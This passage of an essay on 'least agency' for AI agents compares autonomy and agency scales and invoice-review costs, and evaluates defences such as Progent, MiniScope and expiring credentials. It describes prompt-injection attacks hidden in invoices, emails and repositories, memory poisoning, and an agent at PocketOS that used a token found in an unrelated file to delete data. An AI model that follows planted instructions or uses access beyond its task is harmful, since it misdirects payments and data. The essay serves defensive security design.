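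Memory lets one bad decision affect later tasks. Respan points out that an injection stored in long-term memory affects every later session that reads it. Suppose the invoice agent kept notes on suppliers, and a forged email led it to record a new bank account for one of them. A clerk who checked that day's payments would find nothing wrong, but the agent might send a payment to the false account three weeks later.

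Delegation can raise autonomy even when the first agent gains no new powers, because a second agent may take over a subtask that a person would otherwise have handled (Safin and Balta, 2026, *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*). Acquisition is the most direct way around the other limits, as happened at PocketOS.

### Feng's five levels

Published schemes usually combine several of these parts into one scale. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It divides autonomy into five levels named after the user's role.

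| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What control the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps when the user asks, and leaves overall planning to the user | Control of the plan, and a request or approval before each action |
| 2. Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | The ability to take over at any time, and a shared view of progress |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences | A way to give detailed feedback |
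| 4. Approver | Contacts the user only about obstacles, missing credentials and consequential actions | Requests for approval, under conditions the user can set |
| 5. Observer | Makes every decision itself | Activity logs and an emergency off switch |

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues imagine one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools, computer and request. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At level 2, the agent tells the user when a paywall blocks an article, and the user decides whether to get access. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the final report. At level 4, it picks a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level 5 it writes the report without asking anything. Feng and colleagues conclude that a highly capable agent can have little autonomy, and that a weaker one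 can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

The illustration shows that developers can choose how often an agent consults its user. A good choice still depends on the agent's capability and tools, and two of the essay's proposals reflect this. In one, Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and a new tool could invalidate it.

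Their proposed test of autonomy depends on capability more directly. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then repeats the tasks with more and more help from a user until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. A better model would need less help and so reach a higher level, even if nobody had changed how often it must consult its user. The test measures how much autonomy the agent can handle, which is useful to know before deciding how much to give it, but the two amounts can differ.

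### The AWS matrix

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025 by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, defines agency as the scope of actions a system may take, including which other systems it can reach and what it can change there. It defines autonomy as the degree to which the system decides and acts without human intervention. AWS separates the two because agency requires boundaries and permissions, while autonomy requires oversight and controls on behaviour.

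The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with an agent that arranges meetings:

- In Scope 1, "no agency", the user asks for a time, the agent searches two calendars and suggests one, and the user books the meeting.
- In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent suggests a time and books it once the user approves.
- In Scope 3, "supervised agency", the user asks for a meeting and the agent books the best time without further approval.
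- In Scope 4, "full agency", nobody asks. The agent learns from an automatic summary of a meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books a time for them.

Each scope adds a different kind of freedom. Scope 2 adds the ability to change calendars, Scope 3 removes the need for approval, and Scope 4 lets the agent start the work. The agent in Scope 4 may also find its own calendar tools through servers that offer tools to agents, which is a form of acquisition.

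Yet AWS gives agency and autonomy the same rating in every scope: none, limited, high and full. In the meeting example, the agent can make the same changes in Scopes 2 and 3, but AWS raises its agency from limited to high. AWS also says an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but the matrix has no scope for either. The four scopes form a single scale, and in a later post on agent security AWS describes them simply as reflecting a system's autonomy level. This scale is convenient for choosing safeguards when tools and independence grow together, but it is a poor guide for a company that wants to reduce one and keep the other, as least agency often requires. Within weeks, Huang (2025) proposed adding more dimensions in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*.

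Safin and Balta use Feng's levels to measure autonomy and add a separate scale with five levels of agency. At the lowest, a model works only on text that a person supplies. The next three levels add tools that can't reach outside systems, then read-only access to outside sources, then changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts. The highest level includes payments and other changes that are costly to undo. They treat reversibility as part of agency because a payment is equally hard to reverse whether or not a person approved it.

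Safin and Balta call an agent a "supertool" if it has powerful tools but a person triggers each step, and an "autonomous monitor" if it runs by itself but can only read. They consider both workable under strict regulation, and an agent with high agency and high autonomy the hardest to deploy, because people have less chance to correct an agent that works alone. They argue that such an agent should have only the powers it can use reliably without human correction.

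### Where the words conflict

OWASP's entry treats autonomy as one part of agency, while AWS, Feng and colleagues, and Safin and Balta treat the two as separate. Adding an approval point could therefore reduce an agent's agency under OWASP's definition, but the other schemes would count it as a reduction in autonomy. Osmani uses "agency" for how far a single agent goes by itself, which is close to what the others call autonomy.

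AWS uses the word "agency" inconsistently. It says agency is about capabilities and permissions, but its example of an agent with no agency is one that follows a workflow people have defined, in contrast to one that works out for itself how to reach a goal. These agents differ in who chooses the plan, and AWS's definition of autonomy includes how a system chooses between available actions.

The names of the levels can also mislead. Feng's level 3 is called "consultant" because the agent consults the user, though the agent does most of the work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces an older scale by Morris and colleagues, in which "AI as a consultant" contributes only when a person invokes it. At Feng's level 5, the user can change the agent's course only by switching it off. Safin and Balta adapt the same five levels but let the person at level 5 intervene. In AWS's Scope 4, people can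 give strategic guidance, but the agent can start work without a request, whereas Feng's level 5 agent still carries out a user's request.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If a second agent gave the invoice agent its work and approved its payments, the invoice agent would be at level 4, "user as an approver", even though no person had approved anything. A policy that only requires level 4 could therefore permit these payments while the company's managers believe a clerk is checking them. A safer policy would state which actions need a person's approval.

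### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent can read invoices and orders but can't change anything. Every Friday it writes a report on suppliers that seem to overcharge, and a manager stops using some of them based on it. Safin and Balta would class the agent as an autonomous monitor, which they consider low-risk because it can't alter any record. But a supplier could hide a sentence in an invoice that makes the agent report a competitor. Although the manager makes the final decision, if she reads only the report, she relies on facts the agent has chosen.

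OWASP's incident data give some reason to take this case seriously, though they aren't limited to agents of this kind. Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the top in the incident record and near the bottom in the vote. Narrower permissions would not help, because the agent needs to read the invoices. The company could instead limit what the agent decides about the report. An ordinary program could list every price difference above 5%, with the invoice and order prices side by side, and the model could add comments.

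A program with strong permissions and a fixed script presents the opposite problem. Suppose it can pay any amount to any account, always performs the same steps, and uses a model only to read the invoice. Under AWS's definition of agency, it has a high level because of what it can change, but judged by AWS's example of a fixed workflow, it has none. Its exposure to a forged invoice depends on which parameters the model supplies. If the model supplies the amount and the bank account, a forger can redirect money without changing the program's steps. If the model supplies only an order number, and the script takes the amount and account from the company's records, the forger can at most trigger a payment to a real supplier for a real order. The company should still narrow the permissions, because a bug in the script or a stolen credential could lead to any payment they allow.

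Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent with low agency and high autonomy that can only use a calculator but runs continuously without supervision. If its one tool searched a company's orders instead, the agent still couldn't change anything, but it might keep repeating a failed search all night. The company would pay for each call to the model, and the searches could slow the order system for its staff. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. OWASP covers this problem under a separate entry, Unbounded Consumption, so a team that checked only for excessive agency might miss it. The team would need to limit how long the agent runs, because it has no unnecessary tool or permission to remove.

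### The invoice agent in full

The table shows the agency the company first gave its invoice agent, with an example of a narrower setting for each part.

| Part | As first set up | A narrower setting |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Reads the mailbox, searches orders, sends mail and makes payments | A mail tool that sends only standard questions about an invoice |
| Permissions | Can read the whole mailbox, mail any address and pay any amount | Can mail and pay only registered suppliers |
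| Goal | The company asks it to pay valid invoices, and the agent decides which messages contain one | A filter selects the messages |
| Plan | The model decides whether to pay, write to the supplier or stop | A price difference always stops the task |
| Parameters | The model supplies the amount, the recipient and the text of any mail | The program takes the amount and bank account from company records |
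| Length of run | Continues from one invoice to the next without review | Stops after 50 invoices until a clerk has reviewed them |
| Memory | Starts each invoice with an empty record | None needed |
| Delegation | Cannot call other agents | None needed |
| Acquisition | Has no way to add tools or to use a credential it finds | None needed |

The agent keeps no memory between tasks and cannot delegate or acquire tools, yet it ranks at or near the top of the published scales. Because it makes payments without a person's approval, it is close to Feng's level 5 and has the highest level of both agency and autonomy on Safin and Balta's axes. Incoming mail starts its work, as in AWS's Scope 4, although its four fixed tools fall far short of the comprehensive access that AWS associates with that scope.

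The narrower settings also affect one another. For example, if the program gets all bank account details from the supplier register, the company has less reason to require approval for small payments.

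## How much agency a task needs

The company could narrow each of its invoice agent's settings further, and the narrowest option is to have no agent. Before it can determine the least agency the task needs, it has to decide what "needs" means and whether the task needs an agent.

### Tasks that need no agent

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Schluntz and Zhang wrote in December 2024, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the sequence of steps, and a language model carries out some of them. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses the tools. Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. For many applications, it says, a single call to a model is enough if the input includes relevant documents and examples. A workflow suits a task that divides into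 fixed steps, while an agent suits an open-ended problem where nobody can predict the number of steps or specify them beforehand. Anthropic's main reasons are cost, delay and compounding errors, but its advice agrees with OWASP's instruction to avoid unnecessary agents.

Suppose a supplier sends the company a scanned invoice. A script can't interpret the scan, but a model can extract the order number and the amount, and the script can do everything else. A sentence hidden in the invoice could make the model return wrong values, but it couldn't add a step to the script.

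The company may not need an agent even for the invoice with a paragraph about a shortfall. It could use a pattern that Anthropic calls routing, in which a model classifies each input and the program sends it to a matching procedure. The model could label the paragraph as a part delivery, a price change, a replacement for an earlier invoice, or something else. If the label was "part delivery", the program would check the delivery records, and if it was "something else", the program would pass the invoice to a clerk. An agent becomes useful when each finding determines where to look next, for example when a supplier's reply mentions a credit note that refers to goods returned from a different order. If only a few such invoices arrive each month, a clerk can probably deal with them for less than it would cost to build a safe agent.

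Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the test of open-endedness and also advises against using a single agent where the answer has to be right the first time, every time, which is close to what a company wants from its payments. It tells teams that want to start simply to begin with a single-purpose agent, whereas the 2024 post began with a single call to a model. A team that follows only the later guide could easily overlook the option of using no agent.

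### Needs that nobody can list in advance

The tasks that justify an agent are also the ones whose needs are hardest to specify. If a developer could list every step and the tool it requires, they could write a workflow instead. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent often has no developer to write its access policy, only a user who types a request and may know nothing about security.

One request may require permission to write and the next only permission to read, as with the GitLab agent described earlier. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub that, with a broad token, can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the packaged instructions that extend agents,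 therefore defines excess privilege separately for each request.

A system could work out permissions from the text of each task, as an earlier section described. This would help with a coding assistant, whose requests differ in wording. It helps less with the invoice agent, which is told every time to pay the invoice if it is valid. The agent may also need to write to the supplier, depending on what it finds in the invoice and the order. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for an agent's scope to change as its task evolves. Under that approach, "least" means the least agency the task requires given what the system knows so far.

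Logs of past work can narrow the estimate of how much agency a task needs, but they record what an agent used, not necessarily what it needed. The agent may have chosen a powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, and a permission unused for eleven months may be essential for correcting the accounts at year-end. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* treats repeated use as evidence that an agent needs a permission, but not that it can safely hold that permission all the time.

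### Several minimal designs

Even if the company knows everything the task needs, there might not be a single design with the least agency, because the company can loosen one limit and tighten another. It could let the agent propose a payment of any size to any account, and require a clerk to approve each one. Or it could let the agent pay by itself, but only sums below €1,000 and only to accounts in the supplier register, with a clerk handling everything else. The first design gives the agent wider permissions and the second gives it more autonomy, so neither gives it strictly less agency than the other. The company has to choose according to which risk worries it more.

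*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) found the same problem among permissions alone. Xu defines a grant as a set of permissions. One grant is smaller than another if the other allows all the same operations and at least one more. A grant is minimal for a task if it covers the task and no smaller grant does. Xu applied these definitions to the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had two or more minimal grants, compared with 3.2% for Google.

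One of the Google tasks is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. A program can do this with either a permission that allows 286 operations across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery, or a read-only permission that allows 565 operations across 27 services. A company that mostly fears damage to its data would choose the read-only permission, and one that mostly fears leaks might choose the other.

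Scoring privilege as a number doesn't settle such cases. Xu scored the grants on four measures of risk: operations allowed, write operations, services reached and administrative powers. For 28.7% of the Google pairs in which neither grant contained the other, two of these measures gave opposite rankings. Microsoft assigns its permissions a level from 1 to 4, but two minimal permissions for the same task both have level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and the other reaches 11. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables and did not observe working agents, so the percentages don't show how often agents face this problem. They do show that a real catalogue of permissions may contain no single least grant for a task. Adding autonomy to the comparison can't help, because a design would then count as lesser only if it had no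 more privilege and no more autonomy than the other.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) shows that limits on how an agent uses untrusted data can replace some human approvals. The experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as banking and travel booking in which an attacker may have planted instructions in the data, an attack known as prompt injection. A basic agent, which needed a person's approval for every consequential action, required an average of 48.2 approvals over the tasks it completed using OpenAI's o3-mini model. A second agent tracked which data came from untrusted sources and needed approval only when an action broke a rule about such data. It completed as many tasks with 32.4 approvals. A third also hid untrusted text from the model that made the plan, and needed 18.8. However, the comparison covers only prompt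 injection, and a person who reviews every action might also catch ordinary mistakes.

### What "needed" means

Saltzer and Schroeder limited a program to the privileges "necessary to complete the job", but what is necessary depends on how the job is described. If the job is only to pay valid invoices, no agent is necessary, since clerks can do it by hand. An agent can become necessary once the company adds how fast and how cheaply the work must be done. Suppose the company has 1,000 payments to make each month and 40 hours of clerical time to review them, and each review takes three minutes. The clerk can review only 800 payments. That leaves at least 200 for the agent to make without review, so whoever set the clerk's hours also set part of the agent's autonomy, perhaps without realising it.

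"Needed" has two common readings. Under strict necessity, an agent gets a freedom only if the task would be impossible without it. Under proportion, it gets a freedom if the benefit outweighs the risk, even if the task would merely be slower or more expensive without it. Of the two wordings compared earlier, the reported "required" matches strict necessity and HUMAN Security's "justifies" matches proportion.

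Some invented numbers for the invoice example illustrate the difference. Each month the company receives 900 invoices below €1,000, which average €300, and 100 above €1,000, of which 90 average €4,000 and 10 average €50,000. The total is €1.13 million. To isolate the effect of review, suppose the agent handles all 1,000 invoices, including those a script could pay. It gets 0.5% of payments wrong, whatever their size, and the company loses the full amount of each wrong payment. A clerk costs €60 an hour, so a three-minute review costs €3, and the clerk misses 20% of the errors.

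| Payments reviewed | Cost of review | Expected loss | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | €3,000 | €1,130 | €4,130 |
| The 100 of €1,000 or more | €300 | €2,210 | €2,510 |
| None | €0 | €5,650 | €5,650 |

The expected loss in the middle row has two parts. The small invoices total €270,000, and 0.5% of that is €1,350. The larger ones total €860,000, of which 0.5% is €4,300, and the clerk misses a fifth of these errors, or €860.

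A company applying strict necessity would choose the first row, provided it can find the 50 hours, because the agent can do its job without ever making an unsupervised payment. If it applied proportion instead, it would choose the second row, which is the cheapest. The first row costs €2,700 more in review than the second and prevents €1,080 more in losses, so the company would spend an extra €2.50 on review for each euro saved.

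On the same figures, reviewing a payment prevents an expected loss of 0.4% of its amount (80% of 0.5%) and costs €3, so review is worthwhile for payments above €750. The engineer who set a limit of €500 was much closer to this threshold than the one who set €5,000. The threshold falls as the error rate rises. If the agent got 1.25% of payments wrong, it would be €300.

The strict design also depends on the clerk checking 1,000 payments as carefully as 100. If the larger workload made the clerk miss 40% of errors instead of 20%, the company would lose €2,260 a month by reviewing every payment, slightly more than by reviewing only the larger ones.

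### A limit for the worst day

The table assumes that errors happen independently and at a steady rate, which is reasonable for misread invoices but not for an attack. Suppose the company chooses the option in the second row, and an attacker takes control of the agent through a planted instruction. The clerk sees every payment of €1,000 or more, so the attacker has the agent make 500 payments of €900 in one night. The company loses €450,000, about 200 times the expected monthly loss in the table.

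The company could try to include attacks in the average. A 1% chance of such an attack each month would add €4,500 to the expected loss, more than the gap between the best and worst rows. A 0.1% chance would add €450. Nobody has a good basis for choosing between these figures, because the company can't use past invoices to measure how likely an attacker is to target it.

A daily cap limits the loss without requiring an estimate of its probability. The company could stop the agent from paying more than €15,000 a day without review. The small invoices average about €12,900 a day over 21 working days, so an ordinary day fits under the cap. On a busy day, some suppliers would be paid the next day or a clerk would approve the excess. An attacker could take at most €15,000 a day in unreviewed payments, or €75,000 if nobody noticed for five days. The cap doesn't limit payments that a clerk approves,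 and a convincing forged invoice for €50,000 would cost the company more than three days of unreviewed payments at the cap.

### Strict necessity or proportion

The case for strict necessity rests largely on the unreliability of risk estimates. A company can measure the clerical hours it saves by giving an agent more freedom, but it can only guess at the chance of a rare disaster, so weighing the two tends to favour more freedom. An auditor can also ask whether the task could be done without the extra freedom, which doesn't require trusting anyone's forecast. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (CISA, 2026) with the NSA and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations to start with low-risk tasks before they expand an agent's autonomy. The agencies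 also advise "prioritizing resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted in AutoKaam) until security practices and standards mature, which supports strictness as a policy for now.

The argument for proportion is that companies will weigh benefits against risks anyway, and they do it better openly. Under a strict rule, the weighing is hidden in how the company defines the task. If it defines the task as paying all invoices with five hours of clerical time, strict necessity permits the design in the second row, because 100 reviews take five hours. Designs that follow least privilege sometimes rely on proportion too. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a component that withholds data from an agent when the privacy risk isn't justified by "commensurate utility gains".

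*Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on software development with agents, expresses proportion as a formula, which it calls an "Agentic Autonomy Budget". Among the possible plans, an organisation should choose the one with the highest value of

V − λC − μL − νH,

where V is the expected value of the work, C the cost of computing, L the expected loss from failures and H the human attention required. The organisation sets the weights λ, μ and ν, and any plan must first satisfy its mandatory security rules. The invoice calculation is a simple case, in which V and C are the same for every row, H costs €60 an hour and μ is 1. If the company minded losing a euro to errors more than 2.5 times as much as spending one on clerks, μ would exceed 2.5 and the formula would favour reviewing everything. So the two readings can recommend the same design, and the weight shows how much a company must dislike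 losses before they do.

The two standards also give the same result for any freedom that brings no benefit. Permission to delete mail doesn't help the invoice agent do its job, so both rule it out. They conflict only over freedoms that are useful but dispensable, such as making small payments without review. Proportion is more workable for these, as long as the company also sets a hard limit such as the daily cap. Without a hard limit, judging what is proportionate depends on the probability of an attack, which nobody knows.

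### Proposed measures

Several authors have tried to measure an agent's agency, or how much of it is surplus. One proposed measure is the "least agency ratio", from a post by Chris Hughes for Zenity, an agent security vendor. OWASP's launch post lists Hughes among the expert reviewers of its agentic list, but the ratio is Zenity's proposal. Zenity defines it as the measured gap between what an agent may access and how much of that access it may act on autonomously. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on machine and agent identities, repeats the definition and recommends including the ratio in reports to company boards.

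Neither gives a formula or a unit, so the ratio can't be computed. Simply counting operations can make an agent look less constrained after it loses a power it never needed. Suppose the invoice agent can read mail, search orders and send mail by itself, and can make payments and delete mail with a clerk's approval. It may act alone on three of its five operations, or 60%. If the company removes its unneeded power to delete mail, the share rises to 75%. This works against Zenity's aim of using the ratio to find agents whose constraints lag behind their permissions. The definition also leaves out what the task requires, and without that no ratio can show whether an agent has more agency than it needs.

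*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) proposes an autonomy score between 0 and 1 that an organisation can compute from records of what an agent did. The score combines how far the agent generates its own tasks with how far it depends on others' decisions. However, two agents with the same score may differ in whether their tasks require that autonomy.

Surplus agency can be measured when someone already knows which tools are enough for a task. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of simulated tasks that an agent can complete with any of several tools of different power. It measures how often the agent picks a more powerful tool than it needs. Across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents did so more than 30% of the time. Xu notes that the benchmark excludes scenarios in which the difference in privilege was ambiguous. This is reasonable for a test, but companies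 still have to handle ambiguous tasks.

Kolluri and colleagues measure the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. With o3-mini and no approvals allowed, their basic agent completed 24.3% of the AgentDojo tasks, and an agent that took the security rules into account when planning completed 59.1%. A company could use this measure to compare designs that enforce the same rules. Because the rules are fixed in advance, the measure can't show whether they are stricter or looser than the task warrants.

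Other proposals give an agent a budget and stop it when the budget runs out. Zenity's "decision budget" is an allowance of autonomous decisions that a chain of agents uses up as they delegate work, after which a person must authorise more. Zenity doesn't define how much of the budget each decision uses. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives illustrative weights of 1 for permission to read, 3 to write and 9 to administer, which count against the budget for every minute that an agent holds a permission beyond its usual set. The paper acknowledges that the absolute values are arbitrary, and that the budget limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can leak a secret in seconds. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military agents, scores each action from 0 to 1 by how hard it is to undo, and a commander decides how large the total may grow before a person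 must reauthorise the agent. Software can track the totals in these last two schemes, but people have to choose the weights, scores and limits. The daily payment cap is also a budget, and has the advantage of being measured in euros, which are what the company is afraid of losing.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) also uses losses as its measure. It calculates the smallest reserve against losses at which a system would release a given share of an agent's actions. A company could use this to estimate the cost of covering a given amount of autonomy. But in two of the paper's four test settings, no reserve tested was large enough for the system to release 90% of actions.

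Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, makes the most ambitious attempt to calculate how much to delegate. One of the results gives the share of an agent's outputs that a reviewer must check:

share ≥ (p − s) / ((1 − s) × c),

where p is the required success rate, s is the agent's own success rate and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. For the invoice agent, s is 0.995 and c is 0.8. If the company wants 99.8% of payments to be correct, the clerk must review 75% of them. The formula is easy to use, but it counts a wrong payment of €300 the same as one of €50,000. By reviewing only the largest 10% of payments, the company already cuts its expected loss by 61%.

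Azevedo's main formula for how much of each kind of task to delegate gives the largest amount when the agent succeeds about 75% of the time. The amount falls as the agent approaches perfection, because review then finds few errors. The formula may be a sensible way to allocate reviewers' effort, but using it to set agency would lead a company to delegate more of the work that its agent does badly. Azevedo tested the theory on simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so there is little evidence of how it would perform in a working company.

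The paper is more useful on what Azevedo calls masking, in which corrections hide an agent's errors from the people who decide how far to trust it. When the clerk reviews every payment, only one of the invoice agent's five errors a month gets through. A manager who sees only the corrected results might conclude that the agent can safely pay without review, and the company would then have five wrong payments a month again.

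## Giving an agent only the tools and permissions of the current task

The invoice agent needs its payment tool for only a few seconds per invoice. If it keeps access all day, an attacker who takes over the agent can make payments at any time that day. The company can instead grant each permission when a task needs it and withdraw it afterwards, which reduces the agent's agency without taking away anything a task requires. However, according to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials when they set it up, so it holds every tool its role might need during every task.

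### From a request to an expired permission

Take the €1,840 invoice for printer parts. A system that ties access to the task would handle it in five steps:

1. It reads the request, which consists of the company's standing instruction to pay valid invoices and one new message.
2. It works out which tools and permissions the task needs. Here these are reading the message, searching the orders, and paying one supplier up to €1,840 into the account on file.
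3. It issues a credential that carries only those permissions and expires after, say, ten minutes.
4. A checker outside the model compares each tool call, including its values, with the permissions and blocks any call that exceeds them.
5. The permissions lapse when the task ends or the ten minutes run out.

Ordinary software can issue the credential, check the calls and withdraw the permissions. Step 2 usually needs a model's judgement, because people write requests in everyday language. The resulting permissions could be narrower than today's, which let an agent use a bank's transfer function. *PAuth*, by Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, proposes a design that would authorise only the operation that the user's request implies, such as a transfer of $100 to Bob.

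If the model grants too few permissions, the agent can't finish and has to request more, which delays the task. Extra permissions do harm only when something else also goes wrong. The worst outcome is that an attacker chooses the permissions, which can happen whenever the attacker's text reaches the model before it grants them.

A system can avoid this by deriving permissions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside messages. That doesn't work for the invoice agent, because the payee and amount aren't known until the agent reads the invoice. The company could again have the model supply only an order number, then look up the payee and amount in the company's own records.

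People can also limit which permissions a model can grant by mistake. Noyan proposes combining a maximum set of permissions for the agent's role, a classifier that judges which of them the current task needs, and a list of forbidden combinations. An attacker who misled the classifier could then gain only the permissions that the role's maximum and the list allow.

The check on each call is easy to leave out. Mellafe Zuvic (2026) argues in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* that the default settings of common agent frameworks treat showing a tool to the model as authorising its use. Under such a default, once the payment tool is on the model's list, the program will run any payment the model requests.

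Expiry mainly protects against forgotten and stolen credentials. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file would have been useless if it had expired after the job Crane created it for. But expiry can't prevent misuse while a credential is valid, and the agent's deletion took nine seconds.

### How coarse real permissions are

A system can issue a narrow credential only if the service it calls recognises one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* illustrates the difficulty with a GitHub assistant that needs only two of its roughly 40 tools to summarise one repository's issues. If the user has 50 repositories and every tool works on each, the assistant's token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

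An attacker can use the other combinations. The paper cites a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might require permission to write code, or access to a different repository. Users who had to create a token by hand for each request would soon prefer a single broad one.

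GitHub does provide the components for an automatic solution. A program registered as a GitHub App can obtain tokens that cover only named repositories and permissions and expire after an hour. On other platforms, the developer may have to work out which permissions are narrow. Xu notes that Google lists the alternative permissions that would authorise each operation but leaves the developer to choose between them.

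### Rules that tighten without approval

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checker between the agent and its tools. It applies a policy, which is a list of rules of the form

allow (or forbid) *tool* when *conditions*, otherwise *fallback*.

A rule's conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. A rule for the invoice agent might allow the payment tool when the amount is at most €1,840 and the account is the one on file. The checker applies "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else.

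In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Alice's list and the planted instruction both reach the agent as text returned by the mail tool, and following either one requires a tool that the first policy doesn't allow.

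Progent uses a language model to write the first policy and to propose changes as the agent learns more. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and it then takes effect at once. Any other change is an expansion and requires approval, even if it removes more permissions than it adds. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true, makes this comparison. A misled model therefore cannot widen the agent's permissions unless someone, or some rule set up beforehand, approves the change. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It doesn't protect against a first policy that is already too broad, although the model writes that policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text.

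Shi and colleagues tested Progent with OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, or to 2.5% when the first policy was left unchanged. On ASB, a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that the agent remained about as successful at its users' tasks.

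In these main tests, Progent automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The results therefore show that GPT-4o writes good policies under these attacks, but provide little evidence of how much protection the approval requirement adds. An attacker who designed messages to mislead the policy writer might succeed more often.

Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but the invoice agent could need it far more often. If its first policy allowed only reading and searching, each of the 1,000 monthly payments would require an expansion. The company could instead start with a policy that allows the largest payment it would accept without review, such as €1,000 to a registered supplier, and let the model narrow this to the current order. If a hostile invoice stopped the model from narrowing the policy, the original limit would still apply, so the €1,840 invoice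 would go to a clerk.

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. A rule that only caps the payment at the order's total would also fail to stop the supplier who delivers 60 cartridges and bills for 90.

### The smallest set of existing permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) object in *MiniScope* to having a language model write the policy, because the model can make mistakes, attackers can adapt to it, and nobody can guarantee that it will follow an instruction to grant only the minimum permissions. MiniScope calculates the permissions instead. It builds on OAuth, a protocol that lets an outside program use a person's account without their password. Services that use OAuth define scopes, each of which permits a group of operations.

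MiniScope groups an agent's possible tool calls by scope and ranks the groups, treating those that cover more tools as broader and more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope uses integer linear programming, a standard method for optimizing whole-number choices, to search for the smallest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. The agent starts with no permissions, and the user approves new ones as they would for a phone app. MiniScope keeps the user's credentials away from the agent and forwards a call only if the approved permissions cover it.

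MiniScope calculates permissions without using a model, but it works from a plan written by an untrusted agent. If a planted instruction has added "forward the inbox" to that plan, MiniScope will correctly find the smallest permission for sending mail and ask the user to grant it. The user has to notice that a summary shouldn't require sending anything. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* warns that users tend to approve broad increases in permissions to get on with their work.

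Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-generated requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. They measured how small the permissions were, how much time the system added and how often it interrupted the user. They did not measure how many attacks it prevented or how many tasks it caused to fail. When asked to choose the minimal permissions, proprietary language models scored 70–83% for optimality and open-source models scored 20–34%. MiniScope added at most 7% to running time. In a simulation of three months' use of Gmail, its confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. Using the method, the researchers also found six real connectors, the links between assistants and outside services, that had more permission than they needed.

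Which set of permissions counts as "minimal" depends on how MiniScope ranks them. Xu points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. Ranking by number of tools could put a permission that covers a few tools, some of which write data, ahead of a read-only permission that covers many more. A company worried about damage to its data would prefer the read-only one.

MiniScope also can't restrict an agent more precisely than the available scopes allow. If the company's bank offers a single scope for making payments, MiniScope can withhold it until the agent plans a payment. After that, it treats a payment to a fraudster like any other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover extra calls within the same scope, and defend this as a compromise that spares the user more detailed questions.

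### Showing only the next tool

Another approach is to hide tools until the agent needs them. A model can't misuse a tool that the surrounding program doesn't offer and won't run. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which recalculates the list of visible tools at every step.

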